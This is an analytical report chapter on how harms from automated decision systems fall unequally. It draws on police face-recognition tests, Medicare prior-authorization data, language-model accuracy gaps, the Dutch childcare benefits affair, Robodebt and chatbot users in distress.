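Police forces produce some of the clearest figures on exposure. During 2025, officers in South Wales photographed people with a smartphone and used software to compare their faces with custody photographs and other databases. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), citing a Guardian article, reports that ethnic minority people made up 24 per cent of those officers chose to scan but about 7 per cent of the local population. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the figures under freedom of information law. On these figures, an ethnic minority resident was about four times as likely as a white resident to have been scanned.

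The whole population may be the wrong comparison, since officers scan most people because they suspect them of a crime. Ethnic minority people made up 11 per cent of arrests in the area, and relative to arrests they were still about two and a half times as likely to be scanned. Arrests aren't a neutral baseline either, because officers also choose whom to arrest. The numbers are small, at 257 adults and 14 children in the year, and they don't measure the software's accuracy, since an officer decides whom to scan before the software is used.

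Exposure works differently when police search for a face after a crime. They compare a picture, perhaps from a security camera, with photographs of people they have held in custody. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software, British forces run about 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million custody images. Anyone whose photograph is on file, possibly from years ago, is exposed to a wrong match. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, which exposes people whose photographs should no longer be on file.

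In US health insurance, differences in exposure to approval decisions can far outweigh differences in refusal rates. Medicare is the public insurance programme for older people, and about half of its members belong to privately run plans called Medicare Advantage. Almost all of these plans require prior authorization for some services, meaning that the insurer must approve the treatment before it will pay. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy research organisation KFF, gives an average of 1.7 requests per member that year. The average was about 0.02 in traditional Medicare, which requires approval for only a few services.

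In 2024, private Medicare plans refused about 12 requests for every 100 members, roughly 27 times the rate in traditional Medicare, which refused fewer than one for every 200. Comparing only the share of requests refused would make the private plans look more generous, because they refused 7.7 per cent and traditional Medicare refused 22.9 per cent. Many of the refusals were presumably justified, and people as well as software made them, so the comparison measures exposure to an approval process rather than to AI in particular.

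Researchers mostly infer how exposure to AI systems varies with income. To estimate how many poor people are subject to automated decisions, they have to count the members of a welfare or health programme and assume that software plays a part in every case. This gives a large number, but it counts people whose forms the software only sorted the same as people whose payments it stopped. Poor people are probably more exposed, because benefits agencies check only claimants, but these estimates don't show by how much.

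### How often the system is wrong

Error rates are the best measured of the four quantities, at least for face recognition software, because testers who have photographed the volunteers already know the right answers. Testers of fraud software don't know who is honest, and can find out only by investigating both the people the software flagged and those it didn't.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the face search software on the Police National Database. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used photographs of 401 volunteers, drawn from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 custody images with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The testers ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own photograph in the database and 3,914 without it, where the correct result was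 no match. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and reports a match only above a threshold that the user sets.

| Threshold | True matches found | Wrong match, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
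| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black volunteer who was not on file returned a wrong match in 5.5 per cent of cases, against 0.04 per cent for a white volunteer. The gap is real, but the true ratio could be much smaller or larger than these figures suggest, because the white figure's standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, is as large as the figure itself. Among Black volunteers, the rate was 9.9 per cent for women and 0.4 per cent for men, so the average obscures the group at most risk, as a single category did for the women around San Pedro harbour. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2 per cent for people in their twenties and 0.1 per cent for those over 41.

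At a threshold of 0.9, the racial gap in wrong matches disappears because the software makes none. But it also misses more of the people it should find, including 13 per cent of the Black volunteers and 2 per cent of the Asian ones. The Home Office says the software found more than 99 per cent of true matches at the setting the police used. In the laboratory's test, it did that only at thresholds of about 0.8 and below, where the racial gap is wide. Forces had a reason to prefer such a setting. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to keep using a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

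Multiplying unequal exposure by unequal error gives a rough estimate of their combined effect. The laboratory weighted its results by police arrest numbers to reflect a realistic mix of searches, and concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does. By those numbers, police in England and Wales arrested about 2.5 times as many Black men per head as white men. At a threshold of 0.7, searches for Black men returned wrong matches 3.2 times as often as searches for white men. If searches followed arrests, wrong matches would therefore arise about eight times as often per head for Black men as for white men. The person harmed is the one whose photograph comes up, who is usually of the same ethnicity and sex as the person the police are looking for.

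A wrong match does no harm if somebody catches it. The Home Office says in its defence that a trained operator and an investigating officer examine every match, and that police treat the results as intelligence to follow up, never as evidence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) recounts the police inspectorate's findings that some investigators did not know this and that some acted on matches without making enough further enquiries. Officers had also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, whereas the volunteers' photographs were generally good. The error rate that matters to an innocent person is the combined rate for the software and the officers, and neither the laboratory nor the inspectorate gave a figure for it.

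### Where the expected gap was small or missing

Bias varies between systems. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the replacement software, made by Idemia, states that the software has settings with high accuracy and no significant variation between demographic groups. The laboratory also tested Corsight's Apollo 4, which scans passers-by for people on a police watchlist. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that differences between groups were not statistically significant at two of the three thresholds the laboratory considered for police use. Buyers can therefore often avoid unequal error rates, though not everywhere yet. Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports that the gaps persisted in the latest US federal tests.

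Finding no statistically significant difference does not show that error rates are equal. At a threshold of 0.85, the older software wrongly matched 1.2 per cent of searches for Black women and none of those for white people, but the laboratory judged the variation not significant. With only 60 Black women among the volunteers, it would be hard for a difference of that size to reach significance. The laboratory considers a system fair if the differences are not significant, so a smaller test is easier to pass.

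In a street trial, Cambridge University researchers had 188 actors walk past working police cameras in Chelmsford. According to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, the cameras identified about half of the people on the watchlist and very rarely picked out anyone else, but they were more likely to correctly identify Black participants than people from other groups. Essex Police (2026) interprets the trial and a laboratory study as showing no excess of false identifications, which had been the main national concern.

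The trial produced only six false identifications, four of them of Black people, who accounted for 23.8 per cent of the observations, according to the aggregator Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. If the observations were independent, chance alone would give four or more out of six about 3 per cent of the time. They weren't, since the same actors walked past repeatedly, and the researchers called the finding suggestive. The difference in correct identifications is better established and harder to classify. The cameras are meant to find wanted people, but if they find wanted Black people more reliably than wanted white people, the police will arrest more of the former even if the software makes no false matches.

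### Language models and their users

Large language models are also less accurate for some people than for others. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real chatbot requests from Chinese into English at several levels of fluency. They gave the same 5,000 versions to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and had another model score the answers out of five. For each one-point rise in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, the score rose by 0.04 to 0.14. By comparison, making the model ten times larger added about 0.21.

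The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but they did reproduce weaker vocabulary and organization, a disadvantage for people who use a chatbot to make up for limited English. The experiment is limited because a model wrote the "non-native" requests and the scores agreed only moderately with human ratings. Fluency also includes how well the writer develops ideas, so some of the loss may come from asking a vaguer question, which would get a worse answer from a person too.

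Switching to one's own language may not help. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested models in English and 13 other languages on questions that don't depend on culture, and they did better in English throughout. The gap for Chinese and French was roughly half the average gap for the 13 languages. Accuracy also varies with the country a question is about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday life in the United States and 12 per cent of those about Ethiopia. The models in that study are at least ten months old, and newer ones may do better.

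These experiments measure answers well, but a poor answer causes harm only when somebody relies on it for something that matters, such as a benefit form or a dose of medicine. None of the experiments followed users that far. They show unequal error rates but do not measure the other three quantities.

### What the same error costs

The loss that follows an error is the least measured of the four points. The National Physical Laboratory tested images and KFF counted refusals, but neither tracked what happened to people afterward. Evidence about loss therefore has to come from research on households in general, chiefly on their savings.

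Savings affect how much harm an error does. In the example of the invented agency, suppose that people in group B pay the 3,000 euros from savings. People in group A have 500 euros and borrow the other 2,500 for a year at 30 per cent, which costs 750 euros in interest and raises their loss per error to 3,750 euros. When the agency reverses an error, it refunds the 3,000 but not the interest. Group A's expected lasting loss therefore rises from 18 euros per person to 24, or from twelve times group B's loss to sixteen times, although the agency sent everyone the same letter. The two farming families in Andhra Pradesh differed in the same way after the cyclone.

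A sum in euros also leaves out harm that money can't repair. When an insurer refuses to cover a stay in a nursing facility, a family with enough money can pay for it and appeal later. A family without the money may have to take a frail parent home, and if the parent falls, a successful appeal won't undo the injury. Similarly, a salaried employee who spends a night in a police cell after a wrong match has an embarrassing conversation at work, while an agency worker may lose the job.

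Surveys of savings are a reasonable proxy for loss, but they can overstate or understate it. They don't show who has a sister who is a solicitor, or who can get the kind of informal help that the survey in Nepal missed. They also don't identify people who would lose a flat after missing one payment. Direct evidence would require following rich and poor people whom the same software had wrongly flagged, as Winchester did with survivors of the same cyclone.

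### Who gets the loss back

Medicare Advantage has unusually good data on refusals and appeals. KFF counts 52.8 million requests in 2024, of which insurers refused 4.1 million in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the refusals, or about 470,000, and insurers reversed 80.7 per cent of those, at least in part. Appeals therefore improved the result for the patient in roughly 380,000 cases, about 9 per cent of all refusals.

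The figures don't show that four in five of all refusals were wrong, because patients and doctors probably appeal the strongest cases, and some reversals happen because the doctor sends a missing document. The share of wrongly refused requests that patients won back could be almost anything. If insurers reversed every wrongful refusal, patients won back 100 per cent. If the refusals that nobody appealed were wrong just as often as the appealed ones, insurers wrongly refused about 3.3 million requests, and patients won back 11.5 per cent of them. Somebody would have to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed to estimate the actual share.

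Even patients who won their appeals may not have recovered everything, since they waited for treatment. Appeal rates also differed by insurer. Members of Kaiser plans appealed 1.6 per cent of refusals, while members of CVS plans appealed 19.9 per cent. A federal inspector's report in June 2026 found that refusal rates for nursing facility requests varied too. Insurers refused 12 per cent of these requests overall, but individual companies ranged from 0.4 to 23 per cent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026). Differences between patients may explain part of that range.

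The nearest thing to a comparison by income is between insurance programmes. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers the largest insurers in 2025. In Medicare Advantage, they reversed 67 per cent of the refusals that people appealed. They reversed 47 per cent in privately managed Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, where people buy their own policies.

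One explanation is a difference in rights. When a Medicare Advantage insurer stands by a refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, but the other two programmes have no such automatic step. The federal health inspector has suggested that insurers look harder at an appeal when they know an outsider may see it next. If so, the patient's capacity would come from rules and not from personal resources. But the programmes also cover different patients and treatments. In Medicaid, the reversal rate ran from 22 per cent at CVS to 81 per cent at UnitedHealth, a wider range than the gap between the programmes, so poorer patients do not always have a lower chance of winning.

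None of these figures can be attributed to algorithms. Insurers use AI in handling requests, and KFF thinks the typical response time of about a day partly reflects such technology. But insurers do not have to report the reason for a decision or whether software suggested it. The figures show how people fare when any large institution refuses them, and AI-assisted refusals may be better or worse than the rest. Traditional Medicare may offer a clearer test. In January 2026 it began trying out technology such as AI for approving certain services in six states, and researchers could compare refusals and appeals there with those for the same services elsewhere.

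### Passing a fairness test

A common fairness test compares how often a system wrongly flags honest people in different groups. The invented agency's software would pass this test, with a rate of 2 per cent in each group, even though group A lost twelve times as much per person. The test is a sound check on one of the four quantities, but the other three depend on whom the agency checks, how much money people have in the bank and how the agency handles complaints.

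Part of the problem is that the tester's 2 per cent is a share of only the people the agency checked. As a share of everyone in each group, the agency wrongly flags 0.8 per cent of group A and 0.2 per cent of group B. This calculation shows the fourfold gap in exposure and needs no new data except a headcount. Measuring loss and recovery requires contacting the people concerned some months later.

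Equality between the groups can also be a poor target, because the ratio of their losses can fall without either group benefiting. The agency could remove the gap in exposure by checking 40 per cent of group B as well. The ratio would fall from twelve to three, but group A would be no better off and group B would lose 6 euros per person instead of 1.50.

A group with a lower error rate can still bear a heavier burden. If the agency improved its software for group A alone, so that it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of group A and still 2 per cent of group B, it could truthfully say that the system was twice as accurate for group A as for group B. Members of group A would still lose 9 euros each on average, six times as much as members of group B.

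## Can the model explain a real case? The Dutch childcare benefits affair

For more than a decade, until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, stopped their childcare benefit and told them to repay what they had received. NL Times (2026) reports that serious financial trouble and divorces followed, and that some parents lost custody of their children. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims. A self-learning computer model helped officials choose whose claims to check, which is why people often cite the affair as an example of harm from AI. Parliament, the national ombudsman and the data protection regulator all investigated, leaving an unusually full record for judging how much of the harm the software explains.

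### How a small gap became a large debt

Childcare benefit pays part of the cost of registered childcare, and about 583,000 Dutch households were receiving it in 2020. Toeslagen, the department of the tax authority that handles benefits, pays it as an advance, within eight weeks and before anyone has checked the claim. It checks later and reclaims any overpayment, usually long after the family has spent the money. The law behind this took effect in 2005, and paying first was a political choice, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report that the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, completed in July 2020.

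The amount that Toeslagen reclaimed mattered more than the delay. Until October 2019, Toeslagen and the country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, interpreted the law to mean that a parent who couldn't prove she had paid her full share of the costs lost the benefit for the entire year. In an invented example, childcare costs 12,000 euros a year, of which the benefit covers 11,000 and the mother owes 1,000. If she can prove that she paid 900 but not the other 100, she has to repay the full 11,000.

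The criteria officials now use to recognise victims give an idea of how Toeslagen treated people. They appear in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter sent to parliament in July. Toeslagen stopped benefits without assessing the individual case, asked for far more documents than it needed, failed to ask again when something was missing, and refused or cut benefit over the slightest irregularity. It also labelled some parents as guilty of "intent or gross negligence", which barred them from paying in instalments. In another *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), from February, the ministry accepts that some of these parents did owe the money but should still have had a payment plan.

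Toeslagen also acted against whole groups. In 2013 it formed a team with other parts of the tax authority to look for organised fraud, and the team mostly investigated childcare providers. If the team suspected a childminding agency, parents who used it could lose their benefit. The national ombudsman examined one such case, involving 232 families, and concluded in 2017 that Toeslagen had been disproportionately harsh.

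### What the risk model did

Toeslagen had used its "risk classification model" since 2013. It trained the model on correct and incorrect earlier applications, and the model scored new ones between 0 and 1 by how closely they resembled the incorrect ones. The model used several dozen indicators, such as the number of children and the distance between the family's home and the childcare. Each month, staff checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand, but they couldn't see which indicators had produced a score. During the check, Toeslagen could withhold the payment, and it usually asked the parent for evidence.

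One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. A person with both a Dutch and a Moroccan passport counted as Dutch, and the model didn't distinguish between foreign nationalities. The regulator could document the indicator's use from March 2016 to October 2018, although the tax authority says it was in use from 2013. On the scorecard for May 2018, the indicator's two values were nine points apart, but nobody can tell how much that mattered without the weights of the other indicators. The director of Toeslagen said that being a foreigner could never produce a high score by itself. Toeslagen dropped the indicator when retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors.

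The regulator judged this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), which imposed fines totalling 2.75 million euros, records the minister's admission that non-Dutch applicants had a higher chance of a manual check. The fines also covered Toeslagen's storage of Dutch citizens' second nationalities and its use of nationality in investigations of organised fraud. In 2022 the regulator fined the tax authority another 3.7 million euros over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which held data on at least 244,273 people. Officials had consulted that list when building risk models.

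In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator in writing that nationality played no part in choosing whom to check and that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities. Nearly two years later, the director of Toeslagen conceded that these statements were wrong or incomplete.

### Parliament's findings and the compensation scheme

A parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. It found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed ministers, the tax authority, the administrative courts and parliament itself. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. A second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy more broadly, warned in February 2024 that the same thing could happen again.

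The government had expected a few thousand victims. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), its progress report on the compensation scheme, counts 69,577 applicants by the end of 2025, of whom officials recognised 43,753 as victims. Officials calculate what each recognised parent lost, add 25 per cent for material damage and 500 euros for every half-year the problems lasted, and raise the total to 30,000 euros if it is lower. About 60 per cent of victims got this minimum, and the average was about 40,400 euros. Parents with greater losses can claim further compensation, and more than 20,000 had applied for it by June 2026.

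According to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to the lower house of parliament, the scheme had cost about 6.9 billion euros by the end of 2025, of which just over 1.7 billion went on the basic awards. The government has budgeted 11.3 billion in all. The same answers give figures for the scheme's own mistakes and missed deadlines. Officials had turned down 14,805 parents at a quick first check and then recognised them at the full assessment. Courts had ordered the scheme to decide a case by a set date 17,937 times, and it missed the date in 14,083 cases, or 79 per cent.

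The government wants to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027. *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) reports that a foundation, one of the main routes for larger claims, was settling about 300 cases a month in September 2026 and would have to settle at least 675 to meet that target. In October the cabinet proposed a law to clarify the steps and deadlines for support from local councils (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026). Some families will need more than money, and the finance ministry estimates that 750 to 1,500 have lost control of their lives.

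The number of victims is disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC cited sources who said that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not victims, and that senior officials had ignored internal warnings. The dispute is partly about parents whose benefit Toeslagen stopped because they had supposedly not answered its letters. Officials recognised some of them as victims when Toeslagen couldn't show that it had written to them. The government replies that the postal records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent responded. It refuses to reassess the cases, partly because it has promised parents certainty. The true figure could therefore be from about 24,000 to 44,000, and nobody is likely to settle it.

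### Tracing the causes back from the repayment demand

None of the official inquiries used the PAR model, so the analysis here of which causes belong to which layer is original. It starts with the hazard, where the evidence is best, and works back towards the root causes.

The hazard had two parts, the flag and the repayment demand. A flag from the tax authority's model could delay a payment and require a parent to find documents, which is hard on someone who has to pay a nursery that month. The repayment demand did the lasting damage. The evidence for both is strong, since it comes from the authority's own files and the government accepts it. It is unknown how often a flag led to a wrongful demand.

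Several unsafe conditions made the repayment demands ruinous. Parents had already spent the advances, and many were poor. *Far more children taken from homes of victims* (NL Times, 2022) reports that Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, found that the affair mainly hit low-income households, single parents and families with ethnically diverse backgrounds. This is good evidence that many victims had low incomes, but only indirect evidence that they had little savings. The benefit also covers a larger share of childcare costs for poorer parents, so a poorer family that lost a year's benefit had to repay more than a richer family with the same childcare bill.

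Parents also had trouble finding out what they had supposedly done wrong. The tax authority admitted that the staff who checked a flagged claim did not know why the system had picked it, so they could hardly have told the parent. Like the ignorance of people living near the Bhopal plant, this lack of information belongs on both the hazard and vulnerability sides of the PAR model.

The evidence is mixed on whether weak access to legal help was a third condition. A good lawyer could help with paperwork, but on the central question the highest administrative court sided with Toeslagen until October 2019. In 2021 the court concluded in its own review that it had kept to the strict line for too long. Having a solicitor for a sister would have made less difference here than in the earlier invented case of the two claimants. Savings would still have helped, and so would permission to pay in instalments,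 which the "gross negligence" label took away.

The campaign against fraud is the best documented of the dynamic pressures. According to the regulator, political choices shifted Toeslagen's attention towards fraud from 2011 onwards. In 2013 the news broke that a criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. The organised-fraud team and the risk model both date from that year. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the fraud work had to bring in enough money to cover its costs, which gave officials a reason to reclaim as much as they could. That helps to explain why the reclaims were so severe, though it doesn't prove that any official reclaimed a particular sum to meet a target.

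The strict recovery rule has the strongest evidence of any suggested cause, because a court ruling came close to testing its effect. After the court changed its reading of the law in October 2019, parents no longer had to lose a whole year's benefit over a small gap. This didn't require a change in their incomes or the technology.

Staff cuts explain less of the harm. The tax authority lost far more experienced people than it had planned through a voluntary redundancy scheme in 2016, which may have made complaints slower to resolve. But Toeslagen had already stopped the benefits of the 232 families in the ombudsman's case in 2014. Automation is harder to place in a single layer. It is a dynamic pressure because it changed how Toeslagen used its staff, but the flags it produced are part of the hazard.

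The root causes are the hardest to establish. One is the belief that people on benefits are likely to cheat and that the state should punish errors as it punishes fraud. *Policing reproductive labour in the welfare state*, in *Crime, Law and Social Change*, uses the affair to illustrate a sequence from strict conditions for support to surveillance of claimants and then penalties. The affair fits that sequence, but one case chosen to illustrate an argument can't show that the belief caused the rules.

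The other root cause is unequal standing before the state, and here the regulator's findings are more specific. In January 2014, Toeslagen retrieved the records of every benefit applicant with Ghanaian nationality, 6,047 of them for childcare benefit. It was acting on a tip about false charity deductions on the tax returns of 120 to 150 people, and investigators suspected that somebody was exploiting them. The regulator could not work out why this led Toeslagen to search a whole nationality. Toeslagen's own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse. A similar search the next month found 363 Bulgarian applicants, and Toeslagen decided to send letters to 246 whom it considered risky.

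These searches show that officials treated foreign nationals as a suspect group. They don't show that this treatment explains why most of the families were ruined, many of whom were Dutch citizens. The statistics on ethnic background also fit that explanation, but they could partly reflect who used the childminding agencies that came under suspicion.

### Would strict recovery have ruined families without the algorithm?

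Many families were harmed without the risk-scoring model. Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits office, was reclaiming benefits under the 2005 law for years before it had the model, and parents could apply for compensation for those years too. The organised-fraud team found its cases through tips from the police, health authorities and other parts of the tax authority. It sometimes looked up the model's scores to see whether a childcare provider had many high-risk customers, but the tax authority says it never used them to select a case.

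If staff checked 100 applications selected by the model each month from January 2013 to December 2019, they checked 8,400 in total. If each came from a different parent whom Toeslagen then treated wrongly, those parents would make up 19 per cent of the 43,753 recognised victims, or about 35 per cent if 20,000 of those should not have counted. This is a rough ceiling on the model's share. The actual share was probably much lower, because some of the applications really were wrong and some parents must have passed the check. It could be higher, though, because Toeslagen has also said that staff in principle checked every application that scored above 0.8, and there may have been more than 100 of those in some months.

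The example of the mother with the 100-euro gap also separates the effect of the rules from that of the model. Under the strict rule she owed 11,000 euros, whether a model, a tip or a random check had brought her to Toeslagen's attention. Under a proportional rule that let her keep the benefit for the costs she could prove, she would have owed about 92 euros, so the strict rule made her debt about 120 times larger. If a model had flagged her under the proportional rule, she would have faced some weeks' delay and a small bill.

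The scoring model could change who got checked. It gave non-Dutch parents a higher chance of a check, which is a difference in exposure, and the newspaper *Trouw* reported in 2021 that it also gave higher scores to people on low incomes. If so, the parents whom a demand for repayment would hurt most were also more likely to face one, as in the earlier calculation where hazard and vulnerability rise together. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody has published how often the model selected people from each group.

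The strict rules may also have affected what the model learned from its training examples, which were applications that had turned out to be correct or incorrect. If a missing signature or an unproven payment was enough to make an application incorrect, the model learned to recognise parents who had trouble with paperwork as well as any who were cheating. Better engineering would not have solved that problem, because the examples were labelled correctly under the rules of the time.

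### The children taken into care

The authorities took children from some of the parents caught up in the affair. In May 2022, Statistics Netherlands put the number at 1,675 children over six years, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit scandal* (2022), and by November it had raised the figure to 2,090 since 2015, of whom 645 were still living away from their parents that summer. A later official comparison of tax and court records found 1,819 children of 1,168 affected parents, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Targeted support offered to victims of the childcare benefits scandal* (2023). The figures differ because they come from different records, and none of them shows how many of these children would have stayed at home if Toeslagen had left their parents alone.

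In 2022, Statistics Netherlands matched affected families with others who had similar characteristics beforehand, such as income and household type. Affected families faced child-protection measures more often than the average family on childcare benefit, but not more often than the matched families.

On average, the higher rate of child-protection measures seems to have reflected problems that families had before the affair. That fits the PAR model's claim that vulnerability comes first, but it makes the figure of 2,090 children a doubtful measure of what the affair did. Toeslagen's demands fell on families who already had more troubles than most, and using a simple count of their later troubles means attributing all of them to the hazard.

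The comparison's average can hide both families broken by debt and families that got support sooner because officials were paying attention. Officials were still years from finishing their assessments, so some families in the comparison group may have been unrecognised victims, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were. The study also does not cover debt, divorce or depression. It is still far stronger evidence on child protection than the raw counts.

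In November 2026 the district court in The Hague published a ruling that held the state liable for damage to the children of an affected parent, according to the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026). The ruling and the matched comparison can both be right, because a judge has to decide whether the state harmed particular children. Parents had also hoped for the individual review the government had promised of every case in which a child went into care, but in September 2026 it was not going ahead for the time being, EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports.

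### Robodebt

Australia had a similar disaster with much simpler technology. From 2016, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, its welfare agency compared tax office records of people's yearly income with the fortnightly earnings they had reported while on benefits. Where the two didn't seem to match and the person supplied no payslips, the software divided the yearly income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

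An invented case shows the error. A student earns 26,000 Australian dollars in one half of the year and nothing in the other, when she claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. The software averages her earnings over the year and records 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It then calculates that she was overpaid, and she has to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

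In November 2019 the Australian government accepted that it couldn't lawfully base a debt on averaging alone. A federal judge later put the unlawful debts at about 1.76 billion dollars, raised against some 433,000 people. The royal commission into the scheme called it "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims 475 million dollars on top of an earlier settlement that included refunds.

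| Layer | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Root causes | Politicians and officials suspected benefit claimants, and foreign nationals in particular | The minister promised a strong "welfare cop on the beat" |
| Dynamic pressures | Campaign against fraud after 2013; all-or-nothing recovery | Government counted on the repayments as budget savings; staff stopped checking each case |
| Unsafe conditions | Parents had spent the advances and didn't know the reason for the check | People with irregular work had to produce payslips that were years old |
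| Hazard | Flag, tip or group investigation, then a demand for the whole year's benefit | Letter about a mismatch, then a debt based on averaging |
| Technology | Self-learning model with dozens of indicators | Division by 26 |

The first four rows are much alike but the last differs, so a learned model can't be a necessary part of the explanation. Australia's formula needed no training data and gave no special weight to nationality, yet it affected hundreds of thousands of people. In both countries, the state presumed that people owed money and left them to prove that they didn't.

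However, automation seems to have mattered more in Australia than in the Netherlands. Before 2016, Australian officials reviewed about 20,000 cases a year and sometimes averaged incomes by hand. The automated system could send that many letters in a week. This exposed many more people, whereas the Dutch model mostly chose which few claims an official would look at. How many people a system reaches and what happens to them next are better guides to the harm it can do than how much machine learning it uses.

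Two cases are limited evidence, and both are famous because they went wrong. An analyst who knows the outcome can usually find something to put in each layer, an objection critics have raised against the PAR model in general. A harder test would include an equally suspicious agency whose clients came to no harm, or a risk model used in a country with lenient recovery rules.

The dates of the Dutch changes come closest to separating the effects of the software from those of the law. Toeslagen removed nationality from its model in October 2018, which ended the discrimination the regulator had found in it. The all-or-nothing rule lasted for another year, so a parent of any nationality could still lose 11,000 euros over a gap of 100 euros.

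## What happens when there is no single disaster?

Some harm from AI is diffuse, meaning that it spreads over many people or a long time with no single event to mark its start. A Dutch parent could usually point to the letter that demanded her benefit back, but people harmed in this way have no such letter. A lonely man may talk to a chatbot every night for a year and gradually stop seeing his friends. A job applicant may get thirty rejections without knowing that one piece of software produced most of them.

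The PAR model centres on an event. Wisner and colleagues define vulnerability in relation to "a discrete and identifiable event", or a series or cascade of such events. The event has a place and a duration, and it becomes a disaster only when it severely harms many vulnerable people who then need outside aid to recover. The model also tacitly assumes that the people harmed know about the event, as people do when their houses flood.

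### Chatbots and people in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that tiny shares of ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted two of these shares into numbers of people by multiplying them by the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. The same calculation works for an invented town with 20,000 users.

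| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People a week, worldwide | People a week, in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 14 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 30 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 30 |

The rows overlap, since one person can show several signs. Even so, 1.2 million people a week is about two every second. Nobody in the town would notice, because the 30 people don't know about one another and their doctors see no sudden rise in patients. At the same rate, each additional 100 million users would add 150,000 people a week.

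These figures measure distress among users, not harm the chatbot caused. Many of these people would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have got help from the conversation. Wisner and colleagues quote the researcher Davidson on the same problem in disaster statistics. It is easier to compare conditions before and after a disaster, but the right comparison is between conditions with and without it. For the 1.2 million, that requires knowing how they would have fared without ChatGPT.

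The shares could also be quite inaccurate. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 500 of every million users are in crisis, and that a detector catches 400 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. That adds about 1,000 false flags, so the detector flags about 1,400 people, or 0.14 per cent, when the true share is 0.05 per cent. A more cautious detector would miss many of the people in crisis and give too low a share.

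Controlled trials have found little harm to the average user. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes one in which 183 people spent 21 days chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. Overall, the two groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell faster over a semester among students who had a well-being app than among students without it. The benefit did not vary significantly with their mental health at the start, which counts against the idea that chatbots generally do more damage to people who are already unwell. But the app was built for well-being, and results for a general chatbot could differ. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) describes causal evidence as scarce, and notes that one well-known trial compared text with voice but had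 no group without a chatbot.

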